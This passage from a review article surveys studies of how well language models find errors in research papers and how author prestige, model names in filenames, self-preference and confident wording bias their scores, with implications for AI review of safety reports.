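Here $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the share of papers with a serious error. For the same reviewer, precision rises to 78% if half the papers contain a serious error and falls to about 3% if only one in a hundred does. A precision figure from a test set full of flawed papers therefore doesn't apply to ordinary papers.

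A model can easily get high recall by flagging everything. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open models read the full text of articles from eight journals. Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them as having "clear errors", and GPT-OSS-120B did the same for over 90% of the articles from six of the journals. Many published articles contain some error, but a warning on nearly every article doesn't help anyone decide which to check.

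Asking several models, or one model several times, can catch more errors, but it also produces more comments to check. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that lists 10 possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten runs, someone has to read about 100 complaints to find one that matters. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 errors, while the best one, GPT-5.5, caught 71. But GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many of the comments that matched no planted error were correct.

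Researchers who do measure false alarms count them differently. Son and colleagues treated every flag that didn't match a recorded error as false. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models they tested, had a precision of 6.1%, or about 15 unmatched flags for every match. This method probably overcounts false alarms, since a paper can contain errors that nobody has recorded. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) had twelve systems review unaltered papers, then checked each flag with a mix of model judges and calculations. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. This probably undercounts false alarms, because ambiguous flags didn't count as false.

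Votes and complaints about one reviewing tool suggest that false alarms still bother users. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, put the tool, OpenAIReview, online and collected votes on its comments. The comments received 1.44 likes for every dislike, so about 41% of the votes were negative. Users complained most often about false positives and trivial points.

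### Contradictions within a paper

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewing systems notice when a paper contradicts itself. They inserted 1,164 contradictions into 257 papers from five AI conferences. At first they had a model rewrite the paragraph around a random sentence, but some of the resulting errors affected a claim in the abstract and others a trivial detail of the set-up. To grade the errors by their distance from a main claim, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each paper into a graph of its claims, evidence, methods and theorems. An item's distance is the number of links between it and the nearest main claim, so a main claim has distance 0. They then chose one item at each distance, replaced the matching passage with a contradictory one, and made a separate PDF for each contradiction.

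Teo and colleagues compared four systems. LLM-Review cuts long papers short and produces structured feedback. The AI Reviewer, part of an automated research project called the AI Scientist, writes several reviews and merges them. AgentReview simulates a committee of reviewers, authors and chairs. All three ran on OpenAI models. The fourth, Multi-Layered Review (MLR), is their own system and ran on Claude Sonnet 4. It outlines the paper's main ideas in a first pass, adds supporting evidence and looks for weaknesses in a second, and writes the review from its notes in a third. The full system also summarises the appendix and can search the literature, but this test used only the three passes.

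MLR caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next-best system. Detection rates generally fell for all the systems as the contradictions got further from the main claims. MLR had four attempts at each paper, roughly matching the several reviews that two of its rivals produce, but even a single MLR review caught substantially more than the other systems. The judge, o3, almost never credited a catch on unaltered papers but missed about 13% of MLR's genuine catches, so MLR's true rate may be a little higher.

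Some of MLR's advantage comes from the model it runs on. When Teo and colleagues ran LLM-Review on Claude Sonnet 4, it detected considerably more errors, though still far fewer than MLR. Switching models also let LLM-Review read whole papers instead of shortened ones, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the model. Teo and colleagues also report that combining MLR's three passes into one prompt gave comparable performance at about a third of the cost. The benefit may therefore come from the instruction to understand the paper before criticising it rather than from reading it three times.

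Real errors proved much harder to find than planted contradictions. On papers that their authors had withdrawn, MLR's reviews matched the retraction notice 16% of the time, or 26% if raising a similar problem was enough. One reason may be that some of the planted contradictions stood out. People who rated 50 of them judged that 34% didn't flow from the surrounding sentences. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewing systems were designed for machine learning, and some of the notices were too vague to match.

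### Faulty reasoning

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two passages. Faulty reasoning is harder to spot, because each statement can look fine on its own even when the conclusion doesn't follow. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether faulty reasoning changes a model's review at all. They used matched pairs that differ in the soundness of the reasoning, which should affect the verdict.

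One study used a model to trace how each of 133 accepted papers got from its results to its conclusions and main findings, and to break one of the links. Some edits turned a correlation into a causal claim or removed the conditions under which a claim held. Others added an unsupported result to a conclusion, or weakened a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. For comparison, the study included harmless changes to spelling, grammar and layout.

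They then measured how many of each review's comments concerned soundness, what share of the review was positive, and what score it gave. None of the reviewing systems responded significantly more to faulty reasoning than to harmless edits on any measure. To check that the test could detect a response, they paraphrased existing reviews, added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The test detected these changes on all three measures.

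That check was easier to pass than the real test, because paraphrases of one review vary less than newly written reviews. Harmless edits alone changed much of what the real reviews covered, so the models may sometimes have detected a flaw without it showing in the averages. The study also used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1.

More recent results are better. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A single prompt detected 36.8% of the errors in reasoning. OpenAIReview, which checks a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of its definitions and claims, detected 68.4%. But an error counts as detected if a comment mentions it, whether or not it changes the verdict. A model could list a fatal flaw far down a long list of weaknesses, recommend acceptance, and still get credit for finding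 it.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the sounder of two experiment designs. One came from a published machine-learning paper, and the other was the same design with a single flaw added, such as changing two things at once or giving one method more tuning. The median edit changed 2% of the text. Claude Opus 5 chose the sound design in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Random guessing would do so for 25%.

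This score probably understates how often the model can tell the designs apart. Ebadian and colleagues removed the pairs that were easy for models, and their human checks suggest that only about 86% of the pairs are valid. But choosing between two designs when one is known to be worse is easier than finding a flaw in a single document.

The models' explanations show that they sometimes chose the flawed design because they tended to favour designs that looked more specific, open or conventional. In one case, a model recognised that the captions in an experiment leaked information but still preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. A model reviewer could make the same mistake with a safety report, favouring it because it openly describes a bad test.

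### Are newer models better?

When Son and colleagues tested models on the SPOT benchmark in 2025, o3 had the highest recall, at 21.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was second, at 10.1%, and several models scored close to zero. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same errors again.

A year later, Jayaram and colleagues reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55.2% of a subset of SPOT's errors in a single call. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs on the same model, caught 89.7%. PAT divides a paper into sections, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and combines and checks the results.

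The rise from 21.1% to 55.2% exaggerates the progress. The newer test covered only 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science, while the full set includes duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already caught 62.6% when given four attempts. The newer test also used a more flexible grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. PAT can also search Google, which could lead it to a retraction notice. For that reason, Teo and colleagues switched off literature search in their own test on withdrawn papers.

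Litvak's comparison is fairer because he gave older and newer models the same papers. GPT-5.4 caught 56 or 60 errors, depending on how much reasoning it did, and GPT-5.5 caught 66 or 71. But Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 and the newer Opus 4.8 only 52. Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors, so the safest conclusion is that a newer version isn't always better at this task.

The instructions can matter nearly as much as the model. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 2.4% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 45.2% when given detailed instructions on what to check. Instructions also helped the much weaker models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026). Two older open models caught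 12.1% of 145 planted errors, and 22.2% after Alharbi added an instruction to cross-check the paper's claims.

### Which kinds of error models catch

Zubeldia and colleagues found that detection depends heavily on the kind of error. The table compares GPT-5.5, given the detailed instructions, with Skepthical, their system, which combines several models with calculation tools and looks up cited papers.

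| Errors caught | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 79.5% | 91.1% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 91.1% | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| General, including contradictions | 72.7% | 84.4% | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Citations | 18.2% | 57.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |

Models are now good at checking arithmetic, especially when they can run code. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79.1% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers in a single call and 91.1% when it could write and run its own checks. Mathematical criticisms need more caution. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical errors flagged in unaltered astrophysics papers were false alarms, as were 67% of those flagged in unaltered machine-learning papers. Authors who tried PAT also complained that it sometimes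 called a correct proof wrong.

The strongest models catch most contradictions between passages of text, but the evidence on figures is poor. In Alharbi's test, the two older models did worse when they were given the figures, and neither reliably checked a claim against the image. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received.

Finding a citation error often requires opening the cited paper. Skepthical always does this, which explains its lead in astrophysics. Claude could have downloaded the papers but never did. In machine learning, opening the cited papers made little difference, probably because the models had already learned more of that field's literature.

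There is much less evidence about missing controls. Zubeldia and colleagues left them out because they are hard to score objectively, and only two of SPOT's 91 errors concern the experimental set-up. The closest test is Litvak's, which included deleting information from papers. Seven of his 100 planted errors were found by no system, and all seven were deletions. From one paper he cut the details of preregistration (a public plan made before a study begins) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged either omission. But models can sometimes suggest what is missing. In a survey of authors who used PAT before submitting to ICML, 31% of the 733 respondents said they had run new experiments because of its review.

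A careful reader who knows what a good study should include can notice a missing control. Similarly, some reports on chemical and biological danger lack human results, and a model with a suitable checklist might catch that omission. But if a report is otherwise consistent, no reader can discover from the text alone that the developer ran ten tests and reported the best eight, or that the code did something other than what the report describes. Son and colleagues deliberately excluded errors that require outside data or code to detect, so even a perfect score on SPOT would be no evidence that a model can find them.

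## Does the author's name or identity change the verdict?

Telling a model who wrote a document often changes its verdict. This label effect comes from the stated source alone, so it can occur even when the label is false. A separate bias, *self-preference*, is a model's tendency to score its own or its model family's text above equally good text by others, and it can occur without any label.

A matched-pair test can measure a label effect. Self-preference is harder to measure because texts by different authors may also differ in quality. Suppose Claude scores an essay by Claude, labelled as such, above a human essay labelled as human. The gap could come from the label, self-preference or the quality of the essays, and the experiment can't separate them. The experiments so far have used research papers and short essays, not safety reports.

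### Affiliation, gender and career stage

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, varied more details about authors than anyone else. They took 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected, and gave each to nine models with an invented author. In the affiliation test, the author worked at one of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT or ETH Zurich, or one of eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Gondar or the University of Rostock. Each institution had a male and a female author, which gave 16 profiles in each group and 256 comparisons per paper.

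The affiliation usually made no difference to the score, which was a whole number from 1 to 10. Depending on the model, 65% to 97% of comparisons were ties. When the scores differed, the highly ranked institution usually got the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. On accepted papers, it gave the better score to the highly ranked institution in 25.2% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7.4%.

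Whole-number scores can hide small shifts, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues also looked at the probability that a model assigned to each possible score. Suppose a model gives a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4. Its most likely score is 6, and its average is 6.4. If a famous affiliation raises the probability of a 7 to 0.45, the most likely score is still 6, but the average rises to 6.45. Ties mostly disappeared when the researchers compared these averages. Ministral 8B, a small open model, favoured the highly ranked institution in 68.6% of comparisons on accepted papers, up from 4.3% with whole-number scores.

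Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training has made the models appear neutral without removing the underlying preference. A simpler explanation is that rounding hides small differences in any reviewer's scores. A win counts the same whether the gap is 0.01 points or a full point, so a 68.6% win rate shows that the bias is consistent, but not how large it is.

They then set a pass mark for each model and counted how many decisions changed when they added an affiliation to a paper that had none. For QwQ 32B, adding a highly ranked institution moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the pass mark, and adding a lower-ranked one moved 17.5%. Most of these changes therefore came from adding any author at all, and only about 4 percentage points came from the difference in rank. Across the four models for which they report such changes, accepted papers fell below the pass mark 4 to 7 percentage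 points more often with the lower-ranked institutions.

Some of what looks like a preference for famous institutions may be a preference for certain countries. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave each author a name common in the institution's country, and four of the lower-ranked institutions, but none of the highly ranked ones, were in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Vietnam. The overall figures therefore can't separate the effect of the university's reputation from that of the author's apparent nationality, although some of the written reviews mentioned the university. In one, the model wrote that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon, "so that's a good sign", and in another that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". In a few cases a model gave the lesser-known institution the higher score, seemingly to compensate.

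Gender had smaller effects, and the favoured gender varied. With authors at the University of Gondar, Mistral Small gave the woman the higher score in 10.1% of comparisons for accepted papers and the man in 5.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the man the higher score in 19.0% of comparisons for rejected papers and the woman in 13.3%. Career details had larger effects. An author with 100 publications at top venues got a higher score than one with none in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, and the reverse was rare. Several models also gave a senior researcher a higher score than an undergraduate in more than a quarter of comparisons for accepted papers.

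All nine models were small or are now old. The results are good evidence that author details can affect a model's scores, but weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

### How many points is a reputation worth?

To measure the effect of prestige, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score 100 papers from ICLR 2025 on a ten-point scale. They added a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the document, attributing the paper either to a world-leading lab or to a lesser-known institution. Attributing a paper to the world-leading lab raised its score by 0.25 points on average. Attributing it to the lesser-known institution lowered its score by 0.72 points on average, and 88% of the papers scored lower, including some of the best in the sample.

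Wang and colleagues describe the penalty as more than four times the bonus, but their averages give a ratio of about 2.9. The ratio was 4.0 for Gemini 2.5 (0.85 points against 0.21) and 2.0 for GPT 5.1 (0.59 against 0.29).

The asymmetry may depend on what a model assumes about a paper's source when nobody mentions it. If the model already assumes that a polished conference paper comes from a good lab, then "world-leading" adds little, while "lesser-known" counts against the paper. The position of the sentence could also matter, because a system prompt usually contains guidance on how to do the job, and a model may read a remark about prestige there as a hint that prestige should count.

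Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, put the author's identity in a more natural place, an author line below the title. Five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI rated 600 ICLR 2026 submissions under four conditions: no author line, or one describing a little-known researcher, a mid-career researcher, or "a senior researcher well known in the field, with over 100,000 citations". The average rating rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points between the little-known researcher and the famous one in every model except GPT-5.6 Sol.

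These shifts are larger than they look. ICLR's ratings go up in steps of two, so Claude Opus 5's rise of 0.5 points is the same average change as if a quarter of the papers had moved up one step, for example from borderline reject to weak accept. The models also used a narrow part of the scale. Papers that human reviewers rated 2.7 got between 4.3 and 5.6 from the models, and those rated 6.4 got between 5.7 and 6.5. The models' ratings of weak and strong papers differed by at most 2.2 points, and a half-point bonus for a famous author is more than a fifth of that.

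The average size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Zhao and colleagues ran one check that varied how much of the paper the models received and another that varied the instructions. Both included the same default setting, but the gap there between the famous and the little-known author was 0.32 points in one check and 0.18 in the other.

Alharbi added high- or low-prestige affiliations to 165 papers from ICLR 2026 and found no noticeable change in the scores his two open models gave or in the number of planted errors they caught.

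| | Where the information appeared | Papers | Gap between high and low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | System prompt | 100 | 1.06 (Gemini 2.5), 0.88 (GPT 5.1) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Author line | 600 | 0.2 to 0.6 in four models, no rise in GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Alharbi | Author affiliations | 165 | 0.06 (Qwen2.5-VL), 0.05 (Pixtral-Large) |

Alharbi concludes that there was no affiliation bias, but his models were unlikely to show any. With text alone, they gave clear rejects, borderline papers and clear accepts nearly the same average score, between 7.0 and 7.2, while human averages for these groups ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Scores that hardly change with large differences in quality are unlikely to change with affiliation. His low-prestige institutions were also fictitious, so the models had no reputation to associate with them.

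The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more encouraging because it comes from a current model and a large sample. But the same test found an effect in GPT-5.5, from the same developer, so a model may have this bias even if a related model doesn't.

### Do human referees do the same?

Human referees also favour well-known authors. Zhao and colleagues cite studies, going back to an experiment at the *American Economic Review* published in 1991, in which prestigious authors and institutions did better when referees could see who had written a paper. Popov cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees rated a paper as more novel, more relevant and even more clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

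Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in more than 18,000 real submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post their papers on arXiv beforehand, where a reviewer can find them. Zhao and colleagues compared papers posted before the review period with papers that became public only after the decisions or not at all. They scored institutions on a ten-step prestige scale and averaged the scores across each paper's authors. Ratings were 0.071 points higher per step for the papers already online and 0.050 points higher for the others.

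Over the whole scale, that difference adds up to about 0.19 points, less than most of the models' shifts. If only the first author's institution is counted, it falls to 0.06 points and could easily be due to chance. But the comparison is unfair to the models, because the author line showed them the reputation every time, while many human reviewers probably never looked the authors up. If only a third of them did, a difference of 0.19 points would mean an effect of nearly 0.6 points on those who knew. The comparison also errs in the other direction, because authors who post early tend to come from more prestigious institutions, and their papers may differ in other ways. It is unclear from the data whether models or people are more biased.

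Whether reputation ought to count is an open question. Even when reviewers had no posted version of a paper to find, papers from the most prestigious institutions got ratings about 0.45 points higher than those from the least prestigious. If those ratings reflect quality, an author's affiliation is evidence about the paper, and a reviewer who can't judge the paper fully might make fewer mistakes by considering the affiliation.

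By that argument, a reviewer should rely less on reputation as it learns more about the paper. Zhao and colleagues' results don't fit this well. The gap between the famous and the little-known author was 0.39 points when the models received only the abstract, 0.32 when they also received the introduction, and still 0.32 with the full main text. The models may have learned little from the extra pages, but in that case they were using reputation to make up for reading the paper poorly.

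Relying on the author's reputation also makes a review less useful, even if the verdict is accurate. People ask for a review to learn something they didn't already know, and they usually know the author's reputation. A reader of a safety report who trusts its developer gains nothing from a reviewer that trusts the developer for the same reason. The reader may count the same reputation twice, once directly and once through the review.

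### Human names and model names

Other researchers have tested whether a model scores text differently depending on whether the stated author is a person or another model. Popov cites several of these studies, including Haverals and Martin (2025) and Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), which found that models prefer text labelled as human-written. The largest effect he mentions comes from Saraf and colleagues (2025), who labelled model-written texts and found that the label shifted scores by about 12 percentage points, equivalent to 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

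Popov's own test used a much less obtrusive cue, the filename. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored each of his four texts 152 times under each filename. The texts were the chess piece, the exam answer on Cournot competition (a standard model in economics), an assignment for a teaching certificate and a section of a book for general readers. He registered his hypotheses and methods before running the study.

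He reports the results as contrasts between groups of filenames. One can combine these to get the average effect of each name compared with the plain filename, Document.md:

| Name in the filename | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Chen | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| The reviewer's own family | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| The two rival families (average) | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |

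All three models gave higher scores when the filename contained a person's name. When it contained an AI model's name, GPT and Gemini gave lower scores and Claude gave higher ones. The models did not consistently favour their own family. Gemini scored documents with its own name slightly above those with a rival's name, while GPT and Claude did the opposite. Popov included an Asian name because an earlier study had found lower scores for text with a Chinese source, but there was little sign of a penalty. Documents with the name Chen scored about 0.05 points below those with the name Sergey when Claude and Gemini reviewed them, and the same when GPT did.

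All of these averages are small, but they conceal much larger effects on individual documents:

| Difference in score | Assignment | Book | Chess | Cournot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: own name minus rival names | −0.09 | −0.56 | −0.49 | +0.75 | −0.10 |
| Claude: rival names minus plain filename | −0.11 | +0.52 | +0.77 | −0.07 | +0.28 |
| Gemini: Chen minus Sergey | −0.11 | −0.35 | +0.01 | +0.24 | −0.05 |
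| GPT: Chen minus Sergey | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

Sonnet 5.5 scored the book section 0.56 points lower under its own name than under a rival's, but it scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher. Its apparent slight bias against its own name, of 0.10 points, obscures this difference. Under Chen's name, Gemini scored the exam answer higher and the book section lower, and the drop was larger than the gain.

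These are the document-specific shifts that the opening section called $D$. Popov gives a standard error of 0.02 for Sonnet's average of −0.10, which reflects only the variation between calls. The four effects have a standard deviation of about 0.60 across documents, so the standard error of their average is about 0.30. The 95% interval for the average effect on documents in general is roughly −1.1 to +0.9. The study is therefore strong evidence that filenames affected the scores of these four documents, but very weak evidence about the average effect on others.

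The exam answer also shows that such a shift can come from Sonnet choosing a higher score more often. Sonnet tends to reuse a few scores, and three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of its replies. The exam answer averaged 3.56 with the plain filename and 4.25 with Sonnet's name in the filename. If Sonnet had used only 3.5 and 4.5, those averages would mean it gave the higher score 6% of the time without its name and 75% of the time with it. This would produce a spread of scores close to the one Popov reports. Someone who asked for one review under each filename would probably see a one-point difference.

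The effect also depends on how the document reaches the model. In the main study, Popov used a service that removes the names of uploaded files, so he put the filename in the prompt with the text. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, he had Claude Opus start separate copies of Sonnet and pass them the text, and Claude's name made almost no difference (5.57 without it, 5.58 with it). When the copies opened an actual file instead, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. Changing the set-up alone raised the score with the plain filename from 3.56 to 5.57, about three times the effect of the name in the main study. The follow-up used only one document and one model, but tests for label effects should still use the same set-up as the real reviews.

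A reviewer that has to check a method and give reasons, not just score the writing, might be less affected by a filename because it has more to base the score on. It might instead be more affected if the name suggests how trustworthy the method is. Popov chose texts that weren't very good, to leave room for scores to rise, so the effects on excellent documents could also differ.

Renaming a safety report's file would not hide its source from a reviewer, because the report normally names the developer and the model throughout.

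### When the reviewer's own family wrote the text

Popov's first study can't measure self-preference, because he wrote all the texts himself. For his second, he had the same three models each write one text on each of 30 topics, from eigenvalues to Welsh house prices, for a total of 90 texts. The three models then scored every text 12 times under each of eight filenames, the original six plus one with the name Catherine and one marked as a second version.

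If GPT gives its own essays the highest marks, they may just be the best essays. To account for this, Popov used the scores that the models gave to each other's texts to estimate how generous each reviewer was and how good each writer was. He then predicted what each reviewer would give its own family's texts if it treated them like anyone else's. If Claude and Gemini also rate GPT's essays highly, the predicted score for GPT reviewing its own essays goes up. He counted only the part of the actual score above the prediction as self-preference. He made this comparison with the plain filename, so no label was involved.

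| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra score for its own family's text, plain filename | +0.34 | −0.28 | +0.55 |
| Topics on which the extra score was positive | 29 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Its own name minus rival names, on its own text | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| AI names minus human names, all texts | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

GPT and Gemini clearly favoured their own family's writing, and Claude marked its own down. The effect came mainly from the text, not the name. GPT gave its own family's texts an extra 0.34 points with no name attached, and putting its own name on them instead of a rival's added only 0.02. Hiding the author's name would therefore barely reduce GPT's self-preference.

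Labels alone still affected the scores. All three models now scored texts with an AI name about 0.1 points lower than those with a human name, although an AI had written every text. In the first study, Claude had seemed to prefer AI names by 0.12 points. Much of the contradiction comes from a change in the comparison. The 0.12 figure compared AI names with an average of Sergey and the plain filename, and Claude gave the plain filename low scores. When AI names are compared with the two human names alone, Claude's preference in the first study falls to about 0.03 points.

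The larger sample also shows more clearly how much the bias depends on the document. For GPT and Gemini, about 63% of the variance due to labels was consistent across documents. For Claude, this share was about 18%, so correcting for its average bias would leave most of that variance in place.

A model may favour its own writing because it recognises it. Popov cites work by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) showing that models can recognise their own text. But a model that prefers short sentences and clear headings will also write that way and reward that style, whoever wrote the text. The effect on an author who writes differently is much the same in both cases. Popov's method removes differences in quality that the other two reviewers can see, but it can't separate recognition from a preference for the style.

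### Do reviewers favour model-written papers?

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested model-written research papers in a simulation of academic publishing. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write 100 more on the same keywords. The models searched the literature, chose an idea, planned experiments and wrote the paper, but to save time and cost they predicted the results instead of running the experiments. A reviewing system based on DeepSeek-R1 then scored all 200 papers by simulating three referees, a reply from the authors, and an area chair who weighed the reviews.

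The model-written papers averaged 6.21 points and the human-written papers 5.94. When papers on the same keywords were compared, the model-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human-written one 26%. With a pass mark of 6, 78% of the model-written papers passed, compared with 49% of the human-written ones. Li, Gu and colleagues then had a model revise the rejected papers in response to the reviews and submit them again. Every model-written paper had passed after two revisions, but 5% of the human-written papers still hadn't passed after five, including one that human reviewers had accepted at ICLR 2024.

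To see whether the model-written papers were really better, Li, Gu and colleagues asked people to compare 15 pairs. People preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%. The percentages suggest about 30 judgements, in which case the preference for the human papers could be due to chance. Even so, people favoured the model-written paper far less often than the reviewing system, which favoured it in all 15 pairs.

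But these were the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in score, where any error in the system's scores was likely to be largest. The comparison shows that the system was often wrong when it strongly preferred the model-written paper, but not how often it was wrong across all 100 pairs.

This test doesn't isolate self-preference either. DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the papers, but Li, Gu and colleagues report the same pattern when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and a Gemini 2.5 model reviewed them. The bias is more likely a preference for the way language models write in general. A developer could not avoid that bias by choosing a reviewer from another company.

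They propose two causes, one of which is style. The model-written papers were shorter, with shorter sentences, longer words and a more varied vocabulary, though the difference in vocabulary is partly an effect of length, because shorter texts repeat words less. For better evidence, they had a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. Once it had rephrased 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That gain is almost as large as the original gap between human and model-written papers, but some of it may be deserved if the rephrasing made the writing clearer.

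The other proposed cause is an aversion to critical statements. Human-written papers whose abstracts contained more words related to bias, risk or limitations got lower scores. In the model-written papers, which kept a positive tone even on these subjects, such words were associated with higher scores. This is only a correlation, and papers on risk may differ from others in ways unrelated to tone. If the bias is real, a model reviewing safety reports would penalise developers for being frank.

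### The case for ordinary leniency

Some apparent favouritism towards model-written text has a more ordinary explanation. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted texts above 15% as model-assisted. At ICLR, reviewers who had used a model gave ratings 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did on ordinary papers, and 0.63 points higher on model-assisted ones. The 0.38-point difference between those gaps looks like favouritism.

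But the model-assisted papers were also weaker on average, and models are lenient towards weak papers whoever wrote them. When Sharma and colleagues compared the two kinds of review on the same paper, the extra leniency towards model-assisted papers fell to 0.10 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The first comparison can be misleading. Human reviewers gave ordinary papers an average of 5.12 and model-assisted papers 4.15. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would exceed the human ratings by 1.38 points on ordinary papers and 2.35 on model-assisted ones, so it would seem to favour model-assisted papers by 0.97 points.

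Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write reviews entirely on its own, and it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. In a sample of ICLR 2025 papers, it seemed to favour the model-assisted ones by 0.63 points. Among accepted papers only, which excluded the weak ones, the difference was −0.04.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that there is no real favouritism, but their data leave some room for doubt because few papers counted as model-assisted. Only 131 of the model-assisted papers in the within-paper comparison had a middling rating, and another of their analyses found extra generosity of about half a point among middling papers. The measure also depends on the human reviewers. If people mark down text that looks machine-made, models will seem to favour it even when they treat all papers alike.

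Leniency can't explain the other two results as easily. Li, Gu and colleagues compared one reviewing system's scores for both kinds of paper, and leniency alone would have raised both sets of scores, not just those of the model-written papers. Popov's calculation subtracts each reviewer's general leniency before measuring self-preference. Both results could still reflect a preference for a certain style rather than for an author.

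Several of these biases could affect the review of a safety report at once. If a developer's model helps write the report and then reviews it, the report contains both the name and the prose of the reviewer's own family. On Popov's essays, that combination would have raised the scores from GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon and probably lowered those from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Essays on coffee and house prices are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a 200-page report, and even its direction might change.

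## Do wording and framing change the verdict?

A *framing effect* is a change in verdict caused by the wording of a document, or of the request for a review, when the content stays the same. In the document, an author can write "this shows" or "this may suggest", and can dwell on strengths or on limits. In the request, the person asking for the review can tell the model to find flaws or ask it whether a summary is fair. In experiments on research papers, cautious wording has consistently lowered scores. There is less evidence on requests, but some changes to them have shifted scores as much as cautious wording did.

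### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of writing style using 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, with 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 research areas. Some of these researchers had also run the affiliation tests in *Justice in Judgment*. The team had Claude Opus 5 rewrite every paper in four ways. Two versions differed in how confident the writing sounded, and two in how proficient the English seemed. They told Opus to keep every claim, number, citation and technical term, and to keep the length roughly the same.

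For confidence, the instructions varied *hedges*, which soften a claim ("may", "suggests", "likely"), and *boosters*, which strengthen it ("clearly", "demonstrates"). For proficiency, they varied features that linguists have found to differ between native and non-native academic English, such as the range of vocabulary, stock phrases and sentence structures. Both versions had to be grammatical and publishable, so the test doesn't cover papers with language mistakes.

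Six models then reviewed each version separately, without seeing the authors' names. They gave an overall rating from 1 to 10, along with strengths, weaknesses and marks for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity. All six gave the confident versions higher average ratings than the cautious ones. The last two columns of the table show the share of papers that passed a threshold of 4.5 in one version but not the other.

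| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Cautious | Passed only when confident | Passed only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

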